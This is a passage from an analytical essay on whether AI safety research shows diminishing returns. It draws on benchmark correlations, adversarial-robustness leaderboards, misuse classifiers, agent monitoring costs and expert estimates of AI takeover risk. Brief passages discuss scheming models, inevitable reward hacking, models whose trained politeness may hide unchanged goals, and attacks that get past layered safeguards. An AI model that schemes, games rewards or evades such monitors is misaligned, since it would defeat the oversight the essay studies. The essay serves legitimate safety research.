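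Returns curves also depend on all the work done so far, not only this year's. If the specialist workforce has grown steadily and doubled every three years, its total past work equals about 4.3 years of work at the present rate, or some 2,600 researcher-years. Increasing that total eightfold would take another 18,000 researcher-years.

### Separating safety from capability

The obvious way to measure the output of safety research is to use scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, and these scores accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests.

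For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
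|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Being right as often as its confidence implies | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
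| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general capability. A company can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as an advance in safety.

A plot of TruthfulQA scores against spending on safety research would appear to show strong returns even if the research had achieved nothing, because models became more capable over the same years. Controlling for capability doesn't help much. If capability and the logarithm of safety spending both rise almost linearly over time, any mixture of the two fits the scores about equally well.

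The way a benchmark calculates its score can also hide the difference. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they get different Brier scores. This common measure averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it gives the weaker model 0.24 and the stronger one 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' ranking by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that removes the effect of accuracy.

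A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful if researchers hold the model constant and change only the safety method. The debate experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues drew their questions from QuALITY, which has the highest correlation in the table, but they compared judges with and without a debate, so the gain in human accuracy can't have come from switching to a more capable model. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant works in principle, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing it, because earlier conventions of this kind broke down once a benchmark became popular.

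The low correlations are also uncertain. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value between about −10% and 60%. Many of the models were related, which makes the effective sample even smaller. Ren and colleagues also point out that a benchmark may be independent of capability and still measure nothing important.

For image classifiers, scores on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to images altered by an attacker had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy, so better image recognition doesn't seem to improve it. Resistance to such attacks is therefore a more promising place to look for the effect of safety research.

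### Eight years of robust image classifiers

More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that changes to a picture that people hardly notice can make a neural network misclassify it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences against such changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

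| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | No new record |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The record rose by 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and by 8 between 2020 and 2024. Progress also slowed when measured as a percentage reduction in errors, since the share of pictures that the best network got wrong fell by 39% in the first period and by 23% in the second. So this slowdown doesn't depend on the choice of units, unlike the one in computer chips.

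The series is only possible because researchers test every defence in the same way. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on the leaderboard, hardly better than a network with no defence. If progress were measured by counting papers, all four would have counted. Even the standard test can overstate robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. One network from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% after further testing.

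The leading entries use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training picture and teaches the network to classify the altered version. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because of the ten rounds of attack on each picture. Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust networks classify 82% to 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 99.44% for a reference network without such training. This loss of accuracy has shrunk, from a record-holder in 2018 that classified 87.14% of unaltered pictures correctly to one in 2024 that classified 93.68% correctly.

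Some of the gain in robustness came from better ideas and some from more resources, and the leaderboard allows a rough comparison of the two. In 2021, researchers trained a network of a common design on 100 million synthetic pictures and reached 63.38%. In 2023, another team used the same design with a better picture generator and reached 67.31%, about four points higher, with a fifth as many pictures. The two teams may have differed in other ways too.

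Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record, and their results distinguish more clearly between gains from allocating computation better and gains from using more of it. They first used the same amount of training computation as an earlier leading network, which had scored 70.69%, but chose a smaller network and more images. This raised the score by 0.9 points, to 71.59%. They then used much more computation, over 10²¹ operations in all, which raised the score by about 2.1 points, to 73.71%.

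### How much more computation would buy

To predict the effect of larger budgets, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that combines performance on altered and unaltered pictures. For a network with *N* parameters and *D* training pictures, using the best possible synthetic data, the formula is

*L* = 6.69/*N*^0.24 + 9.89/*D*^0.23 + 0.48.

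The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last is a floor that no amount of computation removes.

Training takes computation proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer divides each computation budget between *N* and *D* in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor falls as computation to the power −0.117. A tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about 24% of that part, and halving it takes about 365 times as much computation.

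These returns are worse than logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in computation adds about three quarters as many points as the one before. For realistic synthetic data, the fitted curve implies about 80% robust accuracy at 10²⁵ operations, which is about six points above the 2024 record and takes roughly ten thousand times the computation.

Even with perfect data, the curve levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. They extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that scaling up the known method won't solve the problem at any realistic price.

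Wu, Song and colleagues provide an independent check in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. In 2025 they reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% with a transformer, a different type of network from earlier record-holders. Their smaller transformer had reached 71.31%. They gained the other 3.7 points by using a larger network and training it for five times as many passes. Judging by the training speeds they report, this took about 16 times as much computation, so the gain was about three points per tenfold increase. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts between two and three in this range. The new design scored somewhat better, but its accuracy still seems to rise slowly with added computation.

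As of April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, a network from 2023 still ranks first, at 42.66%. Progress may have become harder, but researchers may also have moved to language models or stopped submitting results. The leaderboards don't track how many people are still trying, so we can't use them to distinguish falling returns from falling effort.

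### The limits of the measure

The 90% ceiling is partly due to a defect in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid. In some, the attack had turned a picture of one animal into a fairly convincing picture of another. Leaving out the invalid pictures raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

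The human study had only three participants, all from the research team, and its estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every picture that the network got right. But it shows how a benchmark can make late progress look slower than it is. As defences improve, a growing share of the remaining errors are on pictures that no defence should be expected to get right.

Some researchers think the field is missing an idea. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) considers the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat", and estimates how many independent directions this set extends in. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the set of "cats" extends in about 3,060 directions. Real pictures of one class vary in only about 20 directions. The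 network's "cats" therefore fill nearly all of the space of possible images, including much that looks like noise to people, and almost any picture is only a small change away from one of them.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to be more robust, as this explanation predicts, but even the most robust were still very far from human perception. If the explanation is right, a training method that shrank these sets to a human size might achieve what more computation can't. Nobody has such a method, and the correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the sets would be enough, but it does give researchers a target other than small gains in accuracy.

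The leaderboard's history fits Kortum's model of research as a search for the best idea about as well as one could expect. If the 98 defences on it were independent draws, the expected number of records would be 5.2. Judging by the papers' venues and dates, there were at least eight. That is above average but within the range of chance, and extra records are likely because later teams built on earlier ones. Eight records are too few to show whether the tail of the idea distribution is thin or heavy.

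### A large saving in misuse classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are a better test of whether a redesign can reduce a cost by a large factor. They include constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that the system increased the computation needed to run the main model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

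The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests. The computing overhead fell more than 20-fold in about a year. If the two refusal rates are comparable, extra refusals per million ordinary requests fell from about 3,800 to about 500.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first classifier screens every conversation and uses very little compute, since it reuses calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier, which uses more. If the first stage uses *s* compute per conversation, the second uses *e*, and a share *f* of conversations reaches the second stage, the average is *s* + *fe*. For example, if *s* is 0.5%, *e* is 50% and *f* is 1%, the average is 1%, whereas running the second stage on every conversation would use twice as much compute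 as the whole 2025 system. The same principle applies when expensive safety measures are kept for the few tasks that need them.

One good design can therefore reduce overhead far more than years of small improvements. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of AI agents uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. A similar reduction may be possible for agent monitoring, although a harmful action spread over hours of agent work is probably harder to detect with little computation than harmful content in a conversation.

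But the new design only reduces the computation needed to run a safeguard by a constant factor, so it isn't a conceptual breakthrough. No one can calculate a return from it either, because Anthropic hasn't published how much research went into the design. The figures are also the company's own, and they describe a single success, while a fair estimate would include failed attempts to save computation.

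### Automated safety researchers

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, the field could expand its effort much faster than it can train people. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI systems acting as researchers were given ten specified failures in AI models to reduce, and mitigated all ten. The work also compares them with 28 human researchers, but Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

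Ten successes out of ten is a strong result for a small sample. By the same calculation as for tests without failures, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on similar problems. A perfect score also leaves no room for a better method to show an improvement. If the AI researchers had fixed nine of the ten problems in half the time, returns to extra effort would look steeply diminishing, but if they had fixed only two by then, the remaining hours would look very productive. To measure how returns change with effort, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of effort and choose problems hard enough that some remain unsolved.

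A direct comparison of AI researchers with people would need to give both groups the same problems, tools, time, computing power and standard for success, because a difference in any of these could explain a difference in results. Even if the AI researchers did better in a fair comparison, that would mainly show that research labour had become cheaper. In Kortum's terms, the field could make more draws, but the thickness of the tail would stay the same.

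The choice of targets also favours automation. When a failure is already specified, an AI system can measure it, try many fixes and keep whichever works best. A safety case for a very capable model also has to cover failures that nobody has observed. An automated researcher might be just as good at finding these, but success on ten known failures isn't much evidence that it would be.

### What experts guess

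None of these measurements shows how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which is what matters most. For that, there are only judgements. Some of the most specific are in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), where he estimated the chance that AI systems take over under several levels of effort to prevent it.

| Level of effort | Time for safety work | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
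|---|---|---|
| A strong international agreement to slow down | About ten years | 7% |
| The US government makes buying time a top priority | One to three years | 13% |
| The leading company spends its own lead on safety | Two to nine months | 20% |
| A few dozen concerned staff at most, in a reluctant company | Little or none | 45% |
| Hardly any effort | None | 75% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the first steps. Going from hardly any effort to a small group of concerned staff lowers the risk by 30 points, and having a company that takes the problem seriously lowers it by another 25. Going from a few months to about two years then lowers it by 7 points, and going from two years to ten lowers it by 6.

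The last two steps each multiply the available time by four or five and reduce risk by nearly the same amount, which is roughly what we would see if returns to time were logarithmic. But an international agreement would also reduce competition, improve security and bring in far more money, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of an extra year of research. Greenblatt also chose the numbers by judgement, so they would reflect any expectation he had of diminishing returns.

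McAleese (2022) made an older, simpler guess in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He supposed that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expected progress to be roughly linear because the growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of their work would offset diminishing returns.

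If the workforce doubles every three years, one point a year means three points per doubling. That fits the logarithmic law, so his guess doesn't contradict Greenblatt's pattern. But the two differ considerably on the value of an early year. In Greenblatt's scenarios, the risk falls by four to five points per year of extra time between several months and two years, and by less than one point per year between two years and ten.

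McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. He accepted an error of up to a factor of ten because he wanted to compare the risk from AI with much smaller risks, such as asteroid strikes. An error that size would be enormous for planning safety research, since the problem would take five years to solve at ten points a year and 500 years at a tenth of a point.

### How much data would reveal the curve

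The robustness results show steeply diminishing returns to computation when the method stays the same. They don't show how quickly returns to research fall, because researchers can also change the method. The yearly records include such changes, but nobody has measured the effort behind them. Findings about small images also may not apply to detecting a scheming model.

Even a good measure of progress for the whole field would leave the shape of the curve uncertain for some time. Suppose we could measure everything specialist safety researchers achieved while the field's total past effort doubled, as it probably did between 2022 and 2025. We could then treat that gain as one unit and compare three curves: a logarithmic law, a square-root law, and a curve that levels off with the exponent Bartoldson and colleagues found.

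| Curve | Gain when effort has risen by half | Gain when effort has doubled | Gain when effort has risen eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 0.59 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Logarithmic | 0.58 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Square root | 0.54 | 1 | 4.4 |

Midway through the doubling, the three curves differ by at most 0.05 units. A measure of progress would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to distinguish them, and no AI safety benchmark is close to that accurate. But for an eightfold increase, the square-root law predicts almost 50 per cent more progress than the logarithmic one.

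All three curves are also smooth. A twentyfold saving like that of the new misuse classifiers would appear on them as a sudden jump, which a curve fitted to earlier years would not have predicted.

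## The argument that the field is young and large ideas are still missing

Past results can't show whether a discovery is coming that would break the trend. People who expect one in AI safety usually point to the youth of the field. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few people have worked on the problem, and not for long.
2. Young fields that few people have worked in hold more undiscovered large ideas.
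3. Some missing idea would lower the cost of safety cases in particular.
4. Researchers can find it, and developers can start using it, in the time left.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 24%.

### How much work has gone into the problem

McAleese counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. The field is about 25 years old if it began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

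Whether that is a small amount of work depends on what "the problem" includes. Statisticians were predicting floods from short records long before anyone applied the same method to language models. Software engineers have been asking since at least 1993 how to show that a program almost never fails, and computer security is a large industry. A safety case draws on all of this. The record in these areas is discouraging, since decades of work have produced no general way to show that a failure rate is tiny without a huge number of tests or strong assumptions.

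Other parts of the problem are new. Before language models existed, nobody could study whether one can tell when it is being tested, or whether it feigns good behaviour during training. The Alignment Research Center's attempt to calculate failure rates from a model's weights is only a few years old. So the argument that the field is young is much stronger for ideas about what goes on inside a model than for ideas about testing or security.

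Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a five-level scale of how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A 2026 essay on an online forum for alignment researchers estimates the labour behind the three middle levels and compares it with the labour in AI safety.

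| Problem | Estimated person-years | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 15,000–30,000 over about 200 years | Safety work only |
| Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million over 69 years | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in total | Mathematical research on the question |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far, over 25 years | Safety and alignment research, including part-time work |

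The figures behind every row are rough estimates from AI models. The essay's author used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the steam-engine work, and Claude and ChatGPT models for the rest. For AI safety, one estimate from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000, and the author could find no clear reason for the difference.

The steam-engine figure also mixes two kinds of work. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years, or about two thirds. The estimate assumes 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. A constant number of inspectors would give 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, so the lower total makes sense only if the inspectorate started small. More importantly, inspection has to be repeated, while most AI safety work so far has been research. Without the inspectors, steam-engine safety took about 5,000 to 10,000 person-years.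 AI safety may already have used that much and achieved far less, which would place it higher on Olah's scale.

The essay's author reaches a similar view through different reasoning. The author thinks AI safety is harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and perhaps 10% to 20% finished. If that progress took 10,000 person-years and progress is proportional to effort, the whole problem would need 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. If returns are logarithmic, it would need many more.

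Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is less willing to rule out the harder levels. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he accepts that alignment would be trivial, or about as hard as building the steam engine, if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can detect. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and has so far seen little evidence against that. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

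P versus NP ranks above Apollo on the scale, even though it has taken far less work, because nobody knows what kind of idea would solve it and few people are able to look for one. The United States reached the Moon by spending enormous sums on a problem that engineers could divide into parts. This difference is awkward for anyone who uses the field's youth to justify a large programme. The more firmly they believe that AI safety still needs a great idea, the closer they place it to P versus NP, where extra money and staff help least.

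### Whether youth is evidence of undiscovered ideas

In Kortum's model, records become rarer as attempts accumulate, so a field that has made 100 attempts should set records a hundred times as often, per attempt, as one that has made 10,000. Wagner-Döbler's finding that young disciplines seemed to follow a square-root law suggests the same pattern. But frequent records don't imply large ideas, because a new record may be only slightly better than the old one.

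Suppose there is a 50% chance that a large idea exists, and that the work so far had a 20% chance of finding it if it does. If researchers have found nothing, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 44%. If the work had an 80% chance of finding it, they should lower the estimate to 17%. In a young field, finding nothing should therefore lower the estimate only slightly, but the field's youth is no reason to raise it. Anyone who says that a young field must contain large ideas still has to explain why the starting estimate was high.

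Perhaps the estimate should start low. People avoid problems on which they see no way to make progress, so a field may have few workers because its problem is intractable. But that can't be the whole explanation for why few people have worked on AI safety. For most of the past 25 years, few scientists expected powerful AI soon, and there was little money for studying its dangers. Many people who stayed away had probably never tried the problem, so their absence is weak evidence of how hard it is.

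The results of those who did try may be better evidence. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* is harsh about early theoretical work. She argues that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and relied on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments. She says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit at the forefront of this work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Stuart Russell studied assistance games, in which a machine has to work out what a person wants, and she says most people now consider this research largely irrelevant to modern deep learning. In her view, early theory helped very little at best, and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the idea that AI systems rigidly maximise a fixed goal.

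Others in the field share some of this criticism. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked what mistakes the field had made. One of the most common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply, so the interviews give only one side of the dispute.

Belrose's critics reply that the failure of MIRI's approach doesn't show that the current approach is working. If the problem is as hard as MIRI believed, MIRI was never likely to solve it. They also doubt her main example of recent progress, the training that turned unruly language models into helpful assistants. They argue that training a model to be polite changes the character it plays but may not change its goals.

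Belrose wrote to oppose a pause in AI development, which she feared would return the field to untested speculation. Her account does not settle whether large ideas are missing. If the early theorists failed because there was no idea to find, their failure counts against the youth argument. Belrose thinks they failed because they had no systems on which to test their ideas. If she is right, most of the years before 2020 hardly count as a search, and the field is even younger than it looks. Her explanation also suggests that a missing idea is more likely to come from experiments on real models than from theory alone, and that someone who expects a breakthrough should want safety researchers to have plenty of access to such models.

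### A new framework or many small results

Some alignment researchers believe that the field has a central problem, and that small results won't add up until someone finds the right framework for it. They expect later AI systems to differ so much from present ones that methods tuned to today's models will stop working. They also worry that AI systems will produce safety research that looks good on a quick reading but is wrong, and that people who don't understand the central problem won't be able to tell. If so, nobody could safely leave the problem to AI systems, because checking their answer would take most of the understanding it was meant to provide.

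Others reply that most fields don't work like this. AI has advanced through better training data, network designs, optimisation methods and chips, and through faster code. A team can usually improve one of these without waiting for the others, and the gains roughly multiply. Ten independent improvements that each cut a cost by 20% together cut it by almost 90%. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have progressed in much the same way.

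People who believe in a central problem reply that these fields look incremental only because researchers have already solved their central problems. But many researchers took a long time to recognise that deep learning had solved a central problem, and some may still not accept it. AI safety researchers could likewise already have a sound basic approach without recognising it. If so, it would be reasonable to keep improving existing methods even though they obviously fall short today.

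Robotics suggests a middle position, that a field can need a few large advances and many small ones. Gearboxes, the power-to-weight ratio of motors, and processor speed each limited robots at different times. Once a component became good enough, engineers turned to small refinements of it, and something else became the main obstacle. An observer's impression of which kind of advance the field needs therefore depends on when they look.

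Another reason to take the central-problem view seriously for safety cases is that risks from separate sources add up, whereas cost savings often multiply. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe from misuse, 1% from stolen weights and 5% from a scheming model, or about 7% in total. Halving the risks from misuse and theft reduces the total only to 6%. Until someone can reduce or measure the largest risk, progress on the others does little for the safety case as a whole. This doesn't show that a single idea would remove the largest risk, which many small improvements might also reduce.

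MIRI once had hopes for mathematical approaches such as decision theory, but now seems to put more effort into persuading people to pause AI development to allow time to solve the problem. The essay on labour considers it unlikely that most existing research is useless and that only one special discovery can help. It expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or aviation safety, where engineers add precautions layer by layer until the result is safe enough. But it accepts that some vital kind of precaution may need a new field of knowledge, just as nobody could make aircraft safe without understanding how air flows over a wing.

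### Whether a cheap solution exists

Even if many ideas remain undiscovered, perhaps none would make safety cases much cheaper. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that there is no "magic" safety insight waiting for an AI scientist to discover, and that safety will need defence in depth and a great deal of work on safety infrastructure, both before and after deployment. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, also says that a simple solution probably doesn't exist, and compares the problem to climate change, which needs many different measures.

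Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards, so that an attack or error has to get past all of them. As with duplicate control channels on an aircraft, this works well only if the safeguards fail independently. If one attack in 1,000 defeats all of them for the same reason, adding more safeguards of the same kind can't bring the rate of successful attacks below one in 1,000.

A layered approach also limits how much a single idea can save. If five layers cost the same, an idea that makes one of them free lowers the total by only 20%. But this limit applies to the cost of building safeguards, and much of the cost of a safety case comes from showing that they work. A reliable way to estimate rare failures, or to find weaknesses that several safeguards share, might lower the cost of evidence for every layer at once. So even if Barak is right about how developers will make AI safe,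 a single idea could greatly reduce the cost of showing that it is safe.

Nayebi (2026) argues more formally, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, that some of the cost is unavoidable. In his model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* objectives, such as honesty, privacy and avoiding harm. Each objective scores every possible situation between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information about which situation they are in. They exchange messages, which represent, for example, the ratings people give a model's answers in training, and update their beliefs after each one. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a small amount ε, except with a small probability δ.

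Nayebi makes the agents perfectly rational, gives them unlimited computing power, and assumes that their messages arrive intact and that no outside adversary interferes. Agreement in the real world can therefore only be harder. Even so, he proves that in some cases any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε).

Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. The agents have to agree on *M* objectives, and there are roughly *N*²/2 pairs of agents. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, while greater precision raises it only slightly. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI system is intractable, and that people will have to agree on a short list of values or decide which ones take priority.

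With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, ignoring an unknown constant factor, which is less than a typical photograph. The bound becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does, for example if almost every situation needs its own objective.

For a narrower class of methods, Nayebi proves a much more demanding bound:

*M* × *N*² × (*D*ν + log(1/ε)).

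Here *D* is the number of possible situations, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. In these methods, the agents first establish a shared set of starting beliefs, and each bit of a message can shift the odds by at most a fixed factor. If a situation consists of just 100 yes-or-no facts, *D* is about 10³⁰, and no real process could exchange that many bits.

He also considers agents with limited computing power that learn about situations by sampling them. They see too few of the rare situations in which mistakes are very harmful. In a large enough space of tasks, this makes some reward hacking inevitable, meaning that a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. Developers who count trials without failures face much the same difficulty.

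These lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that some sets of objectives and beliefs are hard to handle, but real values may be much easier. Similarly, most computer scientists believe that any program for solving large logic puzzles must take an impractically long time on some of them. Engineers still routinely use such programs on industrial problems with millions of variables, because those problems have structure that the programs can exploit. Human values also have structure. For example, the rule "don't delete the only copy of the data" covers a vast number of situations that nobody has to score separately.

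People mostly need each AI system to agree with them, and care less whether the AI systems agree with one another. With a fixed number of people, the number of pairs that matter therefore grows in proportion to the number of AI systems rather than its square. A language model also learns much about what people value from its training text. The theorem still counts that information towards what agreement requires, but developers have to provide most of it anyway to make the model capable.

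The most important difference for safety cases is the number of objectives. Ruling out a catastrophe may involve only a handful, far fewer than covering every human value. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all of them evenly. If developers follow this advice, *M* stays small, but someone still has to find the dangerous situations among a very large *D*.

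A breakthrough can also come with a proven limit. Shannon's 1948 theorem on error-correcting codes includes a lower bound. On a line that flips one bit in ten, any reliable code needs at least about 1.9 transmitted bits for each message bit. Engineers who knew only how to repeat every bit would still have been wrong to conclude that high reliability must take a very large number of transmitted bits for each message bit. Nobody has shown whether safety cases are near such a limit.

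### Whether the idea could arrive in time

Researchers are poor judges of how close a discovery is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. So safety researchers' feeling that a solution is decades off is weak evidence that it is. But people remember this story because Wright was wrong, and have forgotten many pessimistic forecasts that turned out to be right.

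A large programme can speed up a discovery only if people can share the work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* contrasts research with ordinary production, where a company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output. If two research teams do the same work, the second team adds almost nothing, because a second copy of an idea has no extra value. More researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time, and combine the results.

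In 2022 Nate Soares, of MIRI, argued that some of the most important work in alignment can't be done in parallel, because each insight depends on the one before. He compared such work to a researcher retreating to a mountain lair for several years. The forum thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats his examples, which are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

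To see what this would mean for a programme, let *S* be the years of work that researchers must do in sequence, and *P* the researcher-years that they can divide among *n* people. If the two parts can't overlap, the time needed is

*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*.

If *S* is 10 years and *P* is 3,000 researcher-years, the work takes 600 researchers 15 years and 4,800 researchers 10.6 years. Eight times as many people shorten it by less than a third, and no number of people could bring it below 10 years. If *S* is instead 2 years and *P* is 7,800 researcher-years, 600 researchers still take 15 years, but 4,800 could finish in 3.6. Two observers could therefore agree about how long the present field would take but disagree widely about the value of expanding it. Nobody has measured *S* for AI safety, and researchers may not be able to tell which steps were necessary until they have the answer.

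Even if the steps have to come in sequence, extra people can still improve the odds of finding the missing idea. Suppose a researcher who spends ten years on one line of thought has a 5% chance of reaching it. Ten researchers on unrelated lines have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty have a 92% chance. The answer still takes ten years, but the programme is much more likely to find it. This calculation holds only if the researchers think independently, which is hard to arrange. Some people in the field complain that growth has made it more conformist, because newcomers need mentors and tend to adopt their mentors' ideas. If fifty researchers all follow three established lines, they make only about three independent attempts.

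Einstein's example also suggests that sequential work depends on earlier work by others. He had his first insight about gravity in 1907 and finished the theory in 1915, using geometry that mathematicians had developed in the previous century for other purposes. Without that geometry, the theory would probably have taken much longer. A programme that supports many neighbouring subjects might speed up sequential work in the same way, although nobody can say in advance which subjects will matter.

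AI systems might shorten it more directly, because a system that thinks faster than a person could work through the steps in less time. But Barak doesn't expect a clear interval between when AI can do expert-level research on its own and when powerful AI agents are widely deployed. If he is right, an idea that depends on AI researchers would arrive at about the time developers already need it.

Developers also need time to turn an idea into a working method. Engineers did not demonstrate practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit until 1993, 45 years after his proof. Ideas in machine learning can spread much faster. Researchers at Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI was using it for GPT-3 three years later. But developers can test a new network design by training a network and measuring the results. A new method for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe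 is harder to check, because nobody can wait for catastrophes and compare their number with the estimate. Reviewers would first have to test the method on harmless failures, then decide how far to trust it for dangerous ones.

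## How to weigh a possible breakthrough against slow returns

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to find a cheap way of making safety cases. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offers a way to estimate rough odds of success despite this uncertainty, and a common scale for comparing ordinary progress with a breakthrough.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

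Cotton-Barratt assumes that researchers solve a problem completely once total spending reaches some amount *D*, and not at all before. Our estimate of the chance of success rises gradually with spending because we don't know *D*. If we did, it would jump from zero to 100% at *D*. He describes a problem as having unknown difficulty if, roughly, no tenfold range of spending has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

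The simplest belief of this kind is that *D* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. The chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is then

log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose the limits are $100 million and $1 trillion. Spending can increase tenfold four times between them, and each increase adds 25 percentage points. Going from $100 billion to $1 trillion therefore adds as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, but costs a thousand times more. This is the same logarithmic law, applied here to what we can expect from a single problem before anyone knows how hard it is.

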